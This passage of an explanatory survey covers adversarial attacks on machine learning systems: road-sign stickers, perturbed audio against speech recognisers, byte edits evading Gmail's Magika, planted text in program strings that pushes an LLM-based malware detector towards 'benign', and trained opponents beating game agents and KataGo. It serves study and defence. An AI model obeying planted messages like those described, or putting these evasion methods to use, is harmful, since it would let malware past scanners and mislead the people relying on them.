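Larger models were not reliably better. The 7-billion-weight LLaMA2-Chat beat the 13-billion-weight version on two of the three. The largest LLaMA2-Chat fell below 4% on all three when the prompt included three worked examples, but recovered to between 38% and 66% when the prompt also asked it to reason step by step. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found a clearer benefit from size in the Llama 3.1 models, whose accuracy on HANS rose with each increase in size, from 8 to 70 to 405 billion weights.

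GPT-4 was still vulnerable to a different cue. Models often associate words such as "not" with contradiction. When Yuan and colleagues added an irrelevant true statement such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence of ordinary sentence pairs, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 54%. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so these scores are poor evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

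The preference for texture has weakened in some large vision models. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported that their model's relative reliance on shape and texture was closer to people's than that of any earlier model. Again, size does not reliably predict the result. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found a lower shape bias in an 8-billion-weight version of CLIP than in a 5-billion-weight one, although the larger model was more accurate. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image models still relied mainly on texture, but training with language moved them towards shape.

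The large medical models of 2026 still use the hospital cue. More capable models cannot be expected to avoid a shortcut that always works in training, such as the source of the COVID-19 images or the position of the coin, because nothing in the training data favors the intended cue. The correction has to come from other data or from the developer.

Broad training can also create shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models had learned to associate particular sentence structures with particular topics, and that these associations could lead them to answer requests they would normally refuse. The study did not test reasoning models.

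## Attacks on road perception, speech recognition and malware detection

An attacker who edits a digital photograph can set every pixel that the classifier receives. Attackers rarely have that much control when they target cars, voice assistants or virus scanners. A sticker on a road sign reaches the network through a moving camera, a sound has to cross a room, and a malicious program has to keep working after the attacker alters it. Parts of the product outside the model can also block an attack or make it easier.

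### Road signs

PGD computes a change for one exact image, but a car's camera records a different image of a sign at every moment. The sign's width in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign that is 60 pixels wide at 10 metres is 20 pixels wide at 30 metres. At 30 metres, each pixel covers the area that nine pixels cover at 10 metres, so any fine pattern within that area averages out.

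Researchers therefore optimise over many views at once, as they do for patches that have to work in any scene. Write δ for the pattern, M for a mask that confines it to part of the sign, and t for a random combination of distance, angle and lighting. The program looks for the pattern that minimises an average:

E [ L( f( t(x + M·δ) ), target ) ], where the average runs over the random views t

Details that help the attack in one view and hurt it in others cancel out, which favours broad blocks of colour. These are far more visible than a change of 8/255 per pixel value, but drivers are used to seeing stickers and graffiti on signs.

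In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues designed black and white stickers for a real stop sign. A classifier labeled the altered sign a speed-limit sign in every laboratory photograph and in about 85% of the video frames from a moving car. The researchers had the classifier's weights, whereas the weights of a car's system are secret. The classifier also only had to label pictures already cropped to the sign, while a car's system has to find the sign in the scene as well.

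*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that attackers without access to the internals of a commercial car's perception system could consistently mislead it in real driving by altering speed-limit signs. This attack and later ones on commercial cars were each tested on a single car model, so it was unclear how many other cars were vulnerable.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent car models, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from the network, and built each on two research models, which made six versions. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only 25 mph signs, and one recognised both. Testing the six versions on these five pairs of car and sign gave 30 combinations. The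 researchers drove each car past each sign three times.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. It worked every time in the other two, which both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. The original rates were also poor predictors of which attacks would work. The attack with the highest original rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one of the two that succeeded had an original rate of 18.9%.

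### Why hiding a sign is hard

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for these failures. They showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right place. A hiding attack on such a car has to work throughout the approach, because the car stores the sign if it recognizes it even once.

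Suppose an approach contains m separate moments at which the car could recognise a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with probability p. The chances of success over the whole approach are then:

hiding a real sign: pᵐ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

The memory that protects against missing signs also makes false signs more dangerous. With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign on about 3% of approaches but creates a false one on about 97%.

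Researchers had usually reported an attack's average success rate over all video frames. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results for three hiding attacks with a version of the first formula that lets p vary with distance. The attackers had full access to the research models they targeted.

| Attack on a stop sign | Average success over frames (%) | Estimated success over the whole approach (%) |
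|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 56.8 | 6.6 |
| SIB (2019) | 87.1 | 45.1 |
| FTE (2022) | 47.5 | 5.2 |

The calculation treats the moments as independent, but an attack that works at 20 metres probably also works at 19, so the true rates may be higher.

Memory also explains only some of the road results. The only car without this memory resisted every attack, and the only car that missed its stop sign had it. Some attacks must have failed for another reason, most likely that they did not transfer to the cars' unknown networks.

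The tests also made it easier for the cars to recognise the signs in one respect, because they took place in bright sunshine at 5 mph. At that speed a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with about three at 35 mph, so it has more chances to recognise the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars. In their calculations for six research models, the false-sign version of one attack had an estimated success rate of 64%, compared with 12% for the hiding version, so false signs may be the greater risk.

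### Speech recognition

In 2018 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that a small change to a recording could make DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open-source speech recogniser, transcribe it as any sentence they chose.

DeepSpeech estimates the probability of each letter 50 times per second. It then merges repeated letters and drops blanks, so many different sequences of letters and blanks produce the same sentence. Its training loss adds up the probabilities of all these sequences. Carlini and Wagner used this loss to search for a quiet added sound δ that minimises:

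‖δ‖² + c · L( f(x + δ), chosen sentence )

The first term keeps the added sound quiet, the second makes the recogniser transcribe the chosen sentence, and c sets the balance between them. The attack succeeded on every combination of recording and sentence tested. On average, the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the original, so its peaks were about 35 times smaller. A listener would still hear the original words, sometimes with slight noise.

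The attack required full access to the network, and it failed when the researchers played the altered file through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone instead of feeding it directly to the recogniser. Echoes, background noise and the equipment change the sound, much as distance and lighting change the picture of a sign. Hiromu Yakura and Jun Sakuma soon included simulated echoes and noise in the optimisation, and their attack worked over the air for short phrases.

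Training on much more speech has not removed the weakness. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, copes well with accents and background noise, but Raphael Olivier and Bhiksha Raj showed that year that very quiet perturbations could ruin its transcripts or replace them with a sentence of the attacker's choice. In 2024 Vyas Raina and colleagues found a 0.64-second sound that made Whisper produce an empty transcript for over 97% of speech samples when added to the start of the recording. The sound imitates the internal signal that ends a transcript. These attacks relied on Whisper's published weights and on digital files, so they are weak evidence about how easily someone could mislead a closed voice assistant across a room.

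### Files that have to keep working

Many virus scanners use static analysis, examining the bytes of a program's file without running it. An attacker can't change a program instruction slightly, as they could brighten a pixel, because changing one byte may turn it into a different instruction or stop the program from running. The attacker can use a gradient to estimate which bytes matter, but then has to try actual replacements and keep the file valid.

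Malware authors have more freedom than image attackers in how much they change. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, point out that the size of a change hardly matters in malware, because nobody looks at a program's bytes the way people look at a picture. An attacker can double a file's length as long as the malware still works. Certificates that cover only small changes therefore give little protection.

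Attackers can easily add material to malware, but removing it is hard, especially for someone who bought the malware and lacks its source code. Suppose a detector measures what share of a program's text strings look suspicious. A file with 100 suspicious strings out of 1,000 scores 10%, but adding 9,000 harmless strings lowers this to 1%, even though all 100 suspicious strings are still there. A detector can resist this if it uses only quantities that the attacker can increase but not reduce, and if a higher quantity never lowers its suspicion score.

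Gimenez and colleagues prove that such a detector is robust to every change in the stated threat model, however large. They used 40 features of this kind, whereas standard detectors use thousands. Fewer features provide less information, and earlier detectors built on this principle caught considerably less malware. The guarantee fails if an attacker learns to reduce one of the features, for example by replacing one system call with an equivalent one. Their second method learns from examples of attacks to combine such features so that a substitution leaves the total unchanged, but it protects only against the kinds of change in those examples.

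### The Gmail scanner

Gmail checks too many attachments to run every advanced scanner on each. It first does a quick search for known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One tool it uses to identify the type is Magika, a neural network that examines 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. Google had published Magika, and Gmail ran a copy with the same weights, so outsiders effectively had white-box access to this part of the system.

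Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, attacked Magika with Google's permission. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF scanner never examines it. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes, less than 1% of what the network receives, misled Magika in 90% of cases while keeping the file valid. With more changes, the attack always worked.

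The researchers then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their accounts, and it arrived. This demonstration of the full attack was narrower than the tests on Magika. The file also had to get past other checks, and the changes needed for that could stop some recipients' computers from opening it.

Several standard defences gave little protection. Retraining Magika from a different random start lowered the success rate of attacks that changed 10 bytes from 90% to 35%, but attackers could reverse most of that drop by training more substitute models. Adversarial training against 10-byte attacks reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte attacks reduced it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered still succeeded almost every time.

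The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the network receives them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally takes at least ten. A single round leaves enough structure for a network to learn from, while more rounds sharply lower its accuracy. Attackers who copy the method still lack the key, so their substitute models learn from differently scrambled bytes and their attacks transfer poorly to the defended network. Even with 512 substitutes, attacks that changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

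The drop from 90% to 20% overstates the protection, because real attackers aren't limited to 50 bytes. Many formats allow more than 1,000 unrestricted changes, and Nasr and colleagues found that even random changes could mislead the defended model if there were enough of them. Someone who obtained the key and weights, or who could query the system often enough, could still attack it. The defence removes most of the advantage that the published model gave attackers.

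### Drift

Malware changes even when its developers aren't trying to evade a particular detector. New families appear and old ones disappear, while legitimate software adopts new tools and libraries. This distribution shift, which engineers call concept drift, makes a detector less accurate and continues for as long as the detector is in use.

In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) tested 30 Windows malware detectors against both drift and attacks. They trained the detectors on the same files, all from 2017 or earlier, and tested them on files from the same period and on 125,921 files dated 2019 to 2022. They then altered 5,000 programs without changing what the programs did. The changes ranged from small edits to inserting megabytes of material, some of it from harmless software.

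The first two columns of the table give the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most malware and most of its alarms are correct. The attack score averages the share of malware still detected as the alterations grow. The overall score is the mean of the four columns before it.

| Detector | Same period | 2019–2022 | Under attack | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER (decision trees on expert-chosen features) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
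| BBDNN (network on the first 100 KB) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDNN with certified voting over pieces of the file | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv (network on the first 2 MB) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 (bytes arranged as a picture) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

MalConv matches the winner, EMBER, on files from the training period but does much worse on later files and under attack, so most of the difference would not have shown up on an ordinary test set. EMBER's features describe properties such as a file's structure and the system functions it uses, and Ponte and colleagues conclude that this expert knowledge is still useful. Gimenez and colleagues, however, consider some of the same features fragile because an attacker can dilute them. EMBER's lead shows only that it resisted these attacks better than the alternatives did.

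BBDNN may have done well partly by accident. It reads only the first 100 KB of a file, so it probably never processed much of the inserted material. Certified voting made its result worse, perhaps because some pieces of the altered file came from harmless programs and were counted as votes for "harmless".

The size of the drift is uncertain, because the dates came from the files themselves and malware authors can forge them. The best detectors' scores also fluctuated between periods instead of falling steadily. The overall ranking depends heavily on speed, and leaving speed out moves one detector from 22nd place to 4th.

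Developers can counter drift by retraining on recent malware, but this does not make a detector robust to attacks. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested a detector that is updated every month using only a few newly labelled files. Projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks on the detector's numerical features evaded it every time, although an attacker may be unable to build a working program with those features. An attack that altered real programs without breaking them succeeded 13% of the time. Further training on attacked examples cut these success rates to as low as 3.2% and 5.1% respectively, but training against either attack gave no protection against the other.

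### Detectors built on language models

Newer detectors use language models to judge a written description of a program. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) tested a class of models that appeared in September 2026. These models read a text and a question and return a probability for each permitted answer, without writing a reply. In this study, the text was a description of each program's structure, functions and text strings, generated by analysis tools.

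The main model, CLM-8B, classified the program in several ways. The simplest used a single question about whether the program was malware. Another used decision trees to combine the answers to 32 questions about specific behaviours, such as whether the program inserts code into other programs. A third used a small classifier trained on CLM-8B's internal representation of the description, and a fourth combined that classifier's score with the behaviour answers.

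Malware authors control the strings in their files, so they can write messages for the model to read. Basciano and colleagues added 14 such messages to the descriptions, including claims that the program was safe and fabricated evidence of a clean audit. The additions moved 70.5% of CLM-8B's verdicts on malware towards "benign", but only 11.05% of its answers about specific behaviours, which a general claim of safety does not directly address.

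The 70.5% figure counts shifts in probability, including those too small to change a decision. The single question was also a poor detector to begin with, as the share of malware caught by each method shows:

| Malware detected (%) | Without planted text | With planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Single verdict question | 6.5 | 0 |
| 32 behaviour questions | 59.5 | 1.5 |
| Classifier on the internal representation | 88.0 | 72.0 |
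| Behaviour questions and classifier combined | 89.5 | 52.0 |

The method based on behaviour questions almost stopped detecting malware even though few of the answers moved, because the decision trees added up many small shifts. The classifier was the most robust, but it raised false alarms on 23% of harmless files that contained the planted text.

A filter meant as a safeguard recognised all 14 texts and added a warning line to the description, but detection then fell to 33% for the classifier and 28% for the combined method. In the development data, the filter had flagged 17% of harmless files and only 2% of malware, so the warning had become evidence that a file was safe, a shortcut like the hospital markers on X-rays.

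The planted text resembles the paper label that made CLIP call an apple an iPod, since both exploit a model's ability to read. The researchers added the text to descriptions rather than actual programs, but they cite an earlier attack that hid a false story in an unused part of the file and reversed 30 of 35 verdicts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The results on drift were mixed. The combined method detected about 93% of malware over nine months of newer files, with no clear decline, but only 55% of malware from a different collection. A simple statistical model using facts from the same descriptions caught 66% of that malware. The combined method still ranked most of that malware above harmless files, with an AUC of 0.945, so much of the loss came from an alarm threshold that no longer suited the data.

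### What the attacker controls, and what the system adds

| Target | What the attacker can change | What has to survive the change | What the attacker cannot set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road-sign recogniser | The surface of a sign | Drivers see nothing alarming | Distance, angle, light and the car's memory |
| Speech recogniser | A recording, or sound from a loudspeaker | Listeners hear the original words | Echoes, other noise and the microphone |
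| Malware detector | Most of the file, including its text | The program runs and does its harm | Secret keys and the other scanners |

Malware authors have the most control over the input, because they supply all of it and can test it before sending it. An altered file reaches the scanner exactly as the attacker wrote it, whereas a sticker has to work on whichever car comes past.

Surrounding software can make up for part of this difference. Because companies keep the details of their malware detectors secret, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, built their own with three layers. The first compares a file with signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. The second is a static model, and the third runs the program in a simulated computer and examines its behaviour. In the most robust version, signatures stopped about 75%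 of attacks when the attacker did not know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did.

That version needed at least four seconds per file on average, because every harmless program had to pass through all three layers. Faster versions accepted the static model's classification whenever its confidence was high. One of them still caught about 96% of ordinary malware with a false alarm rate of about 1%, but an attacker who got the static model to classify a file as harmless with high confidence could skip the third layer. The third layer was also trained on only 3,373 examples instead of 67,611, and it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The researchers did not optimise attacks against all three layers together, so an attacker who did could succeed more often than these results suggest.

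Nasr and colleagues note that very few real attackers are known to have used gradients to attack a working product, usually because easier methods exist. Gmail was an exception in principle, because fooling the small network that sorted the files was easier than hiding malware from the specialised scanner behind it.

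## Opponents trained to defeat a game-playing agent

A malware author controls the whole file that a scanner reads, while a player in a game can make only legal moves. But each move changes the situation that the other side faces, and researchers have used this to defeat strong game-playing agents with opponents that are sometimes very bad at the game.

### How an agent learns by playing itself

A game agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. It is usually a neural network that takes in the current situation and gives each possible action a probability. In reinforcement learning, the agent starts with random weights, plays many games and receives a reward, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training program estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and adjusts the weights so that the better actions become more likely. PPO, a widely used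 reinforcement learning algorithm, limits how far a single update can change the probabilities.

In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, so it gets stronger as the agent does. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used this method in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* to train an agent for an online strategy game in which two players move armies across a partly hidden map to capture each other's base. Random moves almost never capture a distant base, so training began with the bases a few squares apart and moved them further apart in stages. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. These scores measure its play against people, who had not practised millions of games against it.

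### Changing what the agent sees

The earliest attacks on trained game agents borrowed methods used on image classifiers. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents trained on four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent received the last four screens as small grey images, encoded as a total of 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. A game screen has no correct label, so the researchers treated the agent's preferred action as the right answer and used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) to alter the input so that the agent was less likely to choose that action.

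In many cases, changing each pixel value by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by half or more. That is about a quarter of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, so saving the screen as an image would erase the attack, and the attacker has to change the values inside the agent's software. Another version of the attack concentrated the same total change on a few pixels and did the most damage. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one and the agent missed the real ball, though a person might have followed the fake ball too.

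The attacks also transferred to agents that started from different random weights or learned by a different method. They were less effective when the attacker knew less about the agent, but they still lowered scores significantly in most of the games.

Someone with access to the software could also remove some of the agent's legal moves. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this on self-play agents for poker and other games. An adversary that chose which moves to remove did more harm than random removal. It did 2.2 times as much harm in a poker game with 50 states and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training.

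### An opponent that makes only legal moves

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed that an opponent could defeat strong agents without editing their inputs or removing their moves, which an ordinary opponent cannot do. These agents were simulated robots that Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps, against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to cross a line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. Each robot's network receives data about its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

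The researchers first froze the victim's weights. Its policy π_v then became a fixed rule, although its actions could still be random. Suppose the game is in state s, the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action a_v. The next state is:

s′ = T(s, a, a_v), where a_v is drawn from π_v(s)

T stands for the simulator's physics. The adversary chooses only a, so the victim is effectively part of its environment. This turns the two-player game into a one-player task that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve. The adversary started from random weights, received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or draw, and trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary can play against the victim but has no access to the victim's weights, which Gleave and colleagues call black-box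 access.

A normal blocker beat the runner in 47% of games, while the adversary beat it in 86%. The adversary never learned to block or even stand up. It collapsed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Adversaries in a penalty shootout also won without standing.

An agent might fail like this against any opponent unlike those it trained with. To check, Gleave and colleagues tried opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass, so mere strangeness did not defeat the runner. (They won up to 30% to 50% of the penalty shootouts, where unfamiliar behaviour may explain more.)

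The researchers then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing its joint positions in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner won 99% of games against the hidden adversary, although it did worse against a normal blocker, whose movements it needed to follow. So the adversary had been winning by affecting what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it.

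| Runner | Games won by a normal blocker (%) | Games won by the original adversary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 47 | 86 |
| Original, unable to see its opponent | 78 | at most 1 |
| Retrained against both opponents | 57 | about 10 |

The attack was weaker where the adversary had less freedom. In sumo wrestling, a robot that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did. The researchers had also changed the rules so that a wrestler that fell before any contact lost, rather than drawing as in the original game. The victims had therefore trained under slightly different conditions.

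The adversary did much worse at sumo when four-legged robots replaced the humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having fewer joint positions to vary, 15 instead of 24. They draw an analogy with image classifiers, which are easier to attack when they have more inputs. But four-legged bodies are also harder to topple, so the result only weakly supports that explanation.

### Retraining the victim

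Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal blocker. Training against a random mixture of the two mostly avoided this, as the table shows. But when the researchers froze the retrained runners and trained new adversaries against them, the new adversaries won at least as often as the first had.

The new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first ones had won without touching it. Retraining seems to have removed one weakness and left another that required physical contact to exploit. Gleave and colleagues took this as a reason to try the defence on a larger scale, continually adding new adversaries during training.

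### Exploitability

A win rate against one adversary depends on how good that adversary is. Exploitability removes this dependence by using the best possible opponent. For an agent with policy π:

exploitability(π) = v* − min over σ of v(π, σ)

Here v(π, σ) is the agent's average result against an opponent with policy σ, and v* is the value of the game, the average result when both sides play perfectly. If the two sides have different roles, researchers average over both roles.

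In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the value is 0. Suppose an agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent that always makes the same move earns, per round:

rock: ½ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 = 0

paper: ½ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × (−1) = 0.25

scissors: ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = −0.25

No mixture of these moves can earn more than the best of them, so the agent's exploitability is 0.25, its average loss to an opponent that always plays paper. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. One that plays each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, but it only breaks even against an opponent that always plays rock, which is easy to beat. Low exploitability protects an agent from losses but doesn't make it good at taking advantage of other players' mistakes.

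The measure is also crude in games such as chess and Go, where nothing is hidden or random. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one losing line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to find the flaw.

In large games such as two-player no-limit poker, which has about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, nobody can compute the best opponent against a given agent. Researchers therefore freeze the agent and train an exploiter against it, as in the robot games. The exploiter's winnings are a lower bound on how much the agent can lose, since a better exploiter might win more. In two small games where the exact maximum is known, exploiters that used neural networks won 86% to 97% of it.

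Failing to exploit an agent is weaker evidence about its robustness than succeeding. In chess, Timbers and colleagues could exploit an agent early in its training but not later versions. They suspect that their exploiter never won a game against those versions and so had no reward to learn from. The later versions may have had weaknesses that the exploiter never found.

### What self-play promises and why it falls short

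In theory, self-play should remove every such weakness if training searches every possible policy and eventually stops. In a game that gives neither side an advantage, an agent playing a copy of itself averages zero. If another policy could average more than zero against the agent, training would find that policy and the agent would change. Training can therefore stop only when no policy beats the agent on average, which means that its exploitability is zero.

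Training an agent against a copy of itself may never settle. If the agent favours rock, its copy learns to play paper. Scissors then becomes the best reply, followed by rock again. Fictitious play, a remedy from 1951, trains each new version against the average of all the earlier ones. Over a full cycle of rock, paper and scissors, that average is a third of each. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the average's exploitability shrinks towards zero in general. However, each step requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem, and the method may need a great many steps.

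Cycling is less of an obstacle than researchers had thought. Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods over 7,000 training runs on five games small enough for exact calculation. When carefully tuned and given a bonus for unpredictable play, simple methods such as PPO did as well as or better than methods based on fictitious play and similar theory. Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, have since lowered exploitability by more than 15% relative to tuned versions of the simple methods. In Liar's Poker, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that exploiters won less and less as an agent's self-play continued.

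Incomplete search is harder to fix in large games. An agent in training mostly tries small variations on what it already does, so it can settle on a policy that is safe only against similar opponents. A blocker gains nothing by becoming slightly worse at standing, so self-play is unlikely to produce one that lies down. An adversary that starts from random weights does not have to unlearn standing first.

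Self-play also gives an agent little practice in positions its own games seldom reach. Timbers and colleagues trained a Go agent in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, and their exploiter learned to beat it by playing on until the board was almost full. The agent predicted a certain win when it passed and ended the game, but it lost. The researchers suggest that it had seen such boards only at the very start of its training and had forgotten how to judge them. The computer's scoring rule contributed to the loss, because human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, has since lost to trained adversaries too.

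### Street Fighter and Pokémon

Developers can vary the opponents an agent faces by training it against a population of them. League training, which DeepMind used for the video game StarCraft II, includes agents whose only task is to exploit the main ones. *FightLadder* (2024) tested several such methods on Street Fighter, and Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the results for the best agent from each. Every method trained one agent for the left side of the screen and one for the right, so each table cell has two numbers. The PSRO method weights past opponents by their importance in an equilibrium.

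| Training method | Elo rating | Games won by a trained exploiter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Current opponent only | 1082 / 1164 | 96 / 91 |
| Fictitious play | 1079 / 1150 | 100 / 95 |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97 / 88 |
| League | 1682 / 1503 | 94 / 94 |

On the left side, the league agent is rated 600 points above the one trained only against its current opponent, so it should win about 97% of games between them. Yet exploiters beat the two almost equally often. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently by blocking and kicking low at the right moments. None of these agents was superhuman, and the game's built-in opponent was rated higher than most of them.

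*VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that had come closer to expert level, in the official two-against-two format of competitive Pokémon. Both players choose their moves at the same time, so a predictable player is easy to counter, as in rock-paper-scissors. The best agents learned to imitate human games, then improved through self-play or a related method. The researchers trained separate agents on 1, 3, 10 and 30 teams.

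The strongest agent, which used fictitious play and a single team, won all five matches against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won matches against an expert who had qualified for the World Championships. Angliss and colleagues then trained an exploiter against the best agent for each number of teams, starting from the network that imitated people. After 3 million steps, each exploiter won about 100% of its games, including the exploiter trained against the agent that had beaten the expert. Strong human players also found weaknesses in that agent, and could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

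The single-team agents also beat one another in a cycle, a pattern that a ranking by average results does not show. An agent trained by fictitious play alone won 83 of 100 games against the strongest agent. The strongest agent won 83 of 100 against a third, which beat the first 62 to 38.

*PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a newer Pokémon agent that tries to avoid predictable play by computing its strategy afresh each turn. Its search estimates the outcomes of many pairs of moves and looks for a mixture of moves that no reply can exploit by much. The search assumes that the opponent knows the agent's hidden information, so the agent plays cautiously but never benefits from what the opponent doesn't know. Yu reports that the agent is robust even to an opponent trained with knowledge of its strategy. Against people it is good but not superhuman. It won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches online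 and at its peak ranked among the format's top 500 players. Without the search, its network loses even to a simple program that looks a short way ahead.

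## How superhuman Go programs are beaten, and attempts to repair them

KataGo, a free Go program first released in 2019, plays far better than the best professionals. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beats KataGo in about 97% of games but loses to amateurs. They used the same basic method as in the robot games, keeping KataGo fixed while training the opponent against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness and found new attacks that beat all three.

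### Capture and search

Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because an enemy stone placed in either eye would have no liberties. Two passes in a row end the game. Under KataGo's usual computer rules, players then score one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection that only their stones surround.

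KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a board and produces a probability for each possible next move, along with an estimate of the chance of winning. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. It starts from the current board and repeatedly steps to the move c with the highest total:

average value after c + α × p(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

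Here p(c) is the network's probability for move c, N is the number of positions in this part of the tree, n(c) is the number that follow move c, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search picks the move that looks best for the opponent. When the search reaches a new position, it runs the network on that position and updates the averages along the path. After searching, KataGo usually plays the move it has explored most. The number of positions it examines before a move is its number of visits.

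If two moves look equally good, the formula makes the search explore one with a probability of 50% about 500 times as often as one with a probability of 0.1%. This saves a lot of computation when the network is right. But if a danger appears only after several moves that the network considers unlikely, the search may need a huge number of visits to find it.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, training its network to match the moves its search chose and to predict the winner. Wang and colleagues estimate that their main target, the strongest KataGo network of 2022, plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman above 128 search visits per move. At 512 visits, they put its rating more than 600 points above the top human player's.

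### Training an opponent for KataGo

The researchers had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network but not see its weights. The adversary made only legal moves, and its network had about 1 million weights, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

In self-play, a program's search can use its own network to predict the opponent's moves, because the opponent is a copy. An adversary that did this would predict KataGo's moves as if KataGo played like the adversary. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the adversary's search to draw KataGo's replies from KataGo's network. This models KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it plays with search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's search for every predicted reply, which multiplies the compute by the number of visits in that search.

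The adversary started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full program, so it trained against increasingly strong victims. In the most successful attack, it first played an early, weak version of KataGo and moved to a later one each time it won more than half of its games. Once it reached the newest version, the researchers kept increasing that version's visits, up to 131,072. The adversary could learn even from games it lost, because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point on the board.

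### The passing trick

The first adversary secured one corner and scattered weak stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. Human players would agree at the end that these stones were dead and remove them. Under the computer rules the stones stay, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. KataGo passed while behind on this count, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with KataGo losing.

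This adversary was trained with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in 247 and lost all 247. After its last move before passing, it predicted on average that it would win by 135 points, but it lost by 86.

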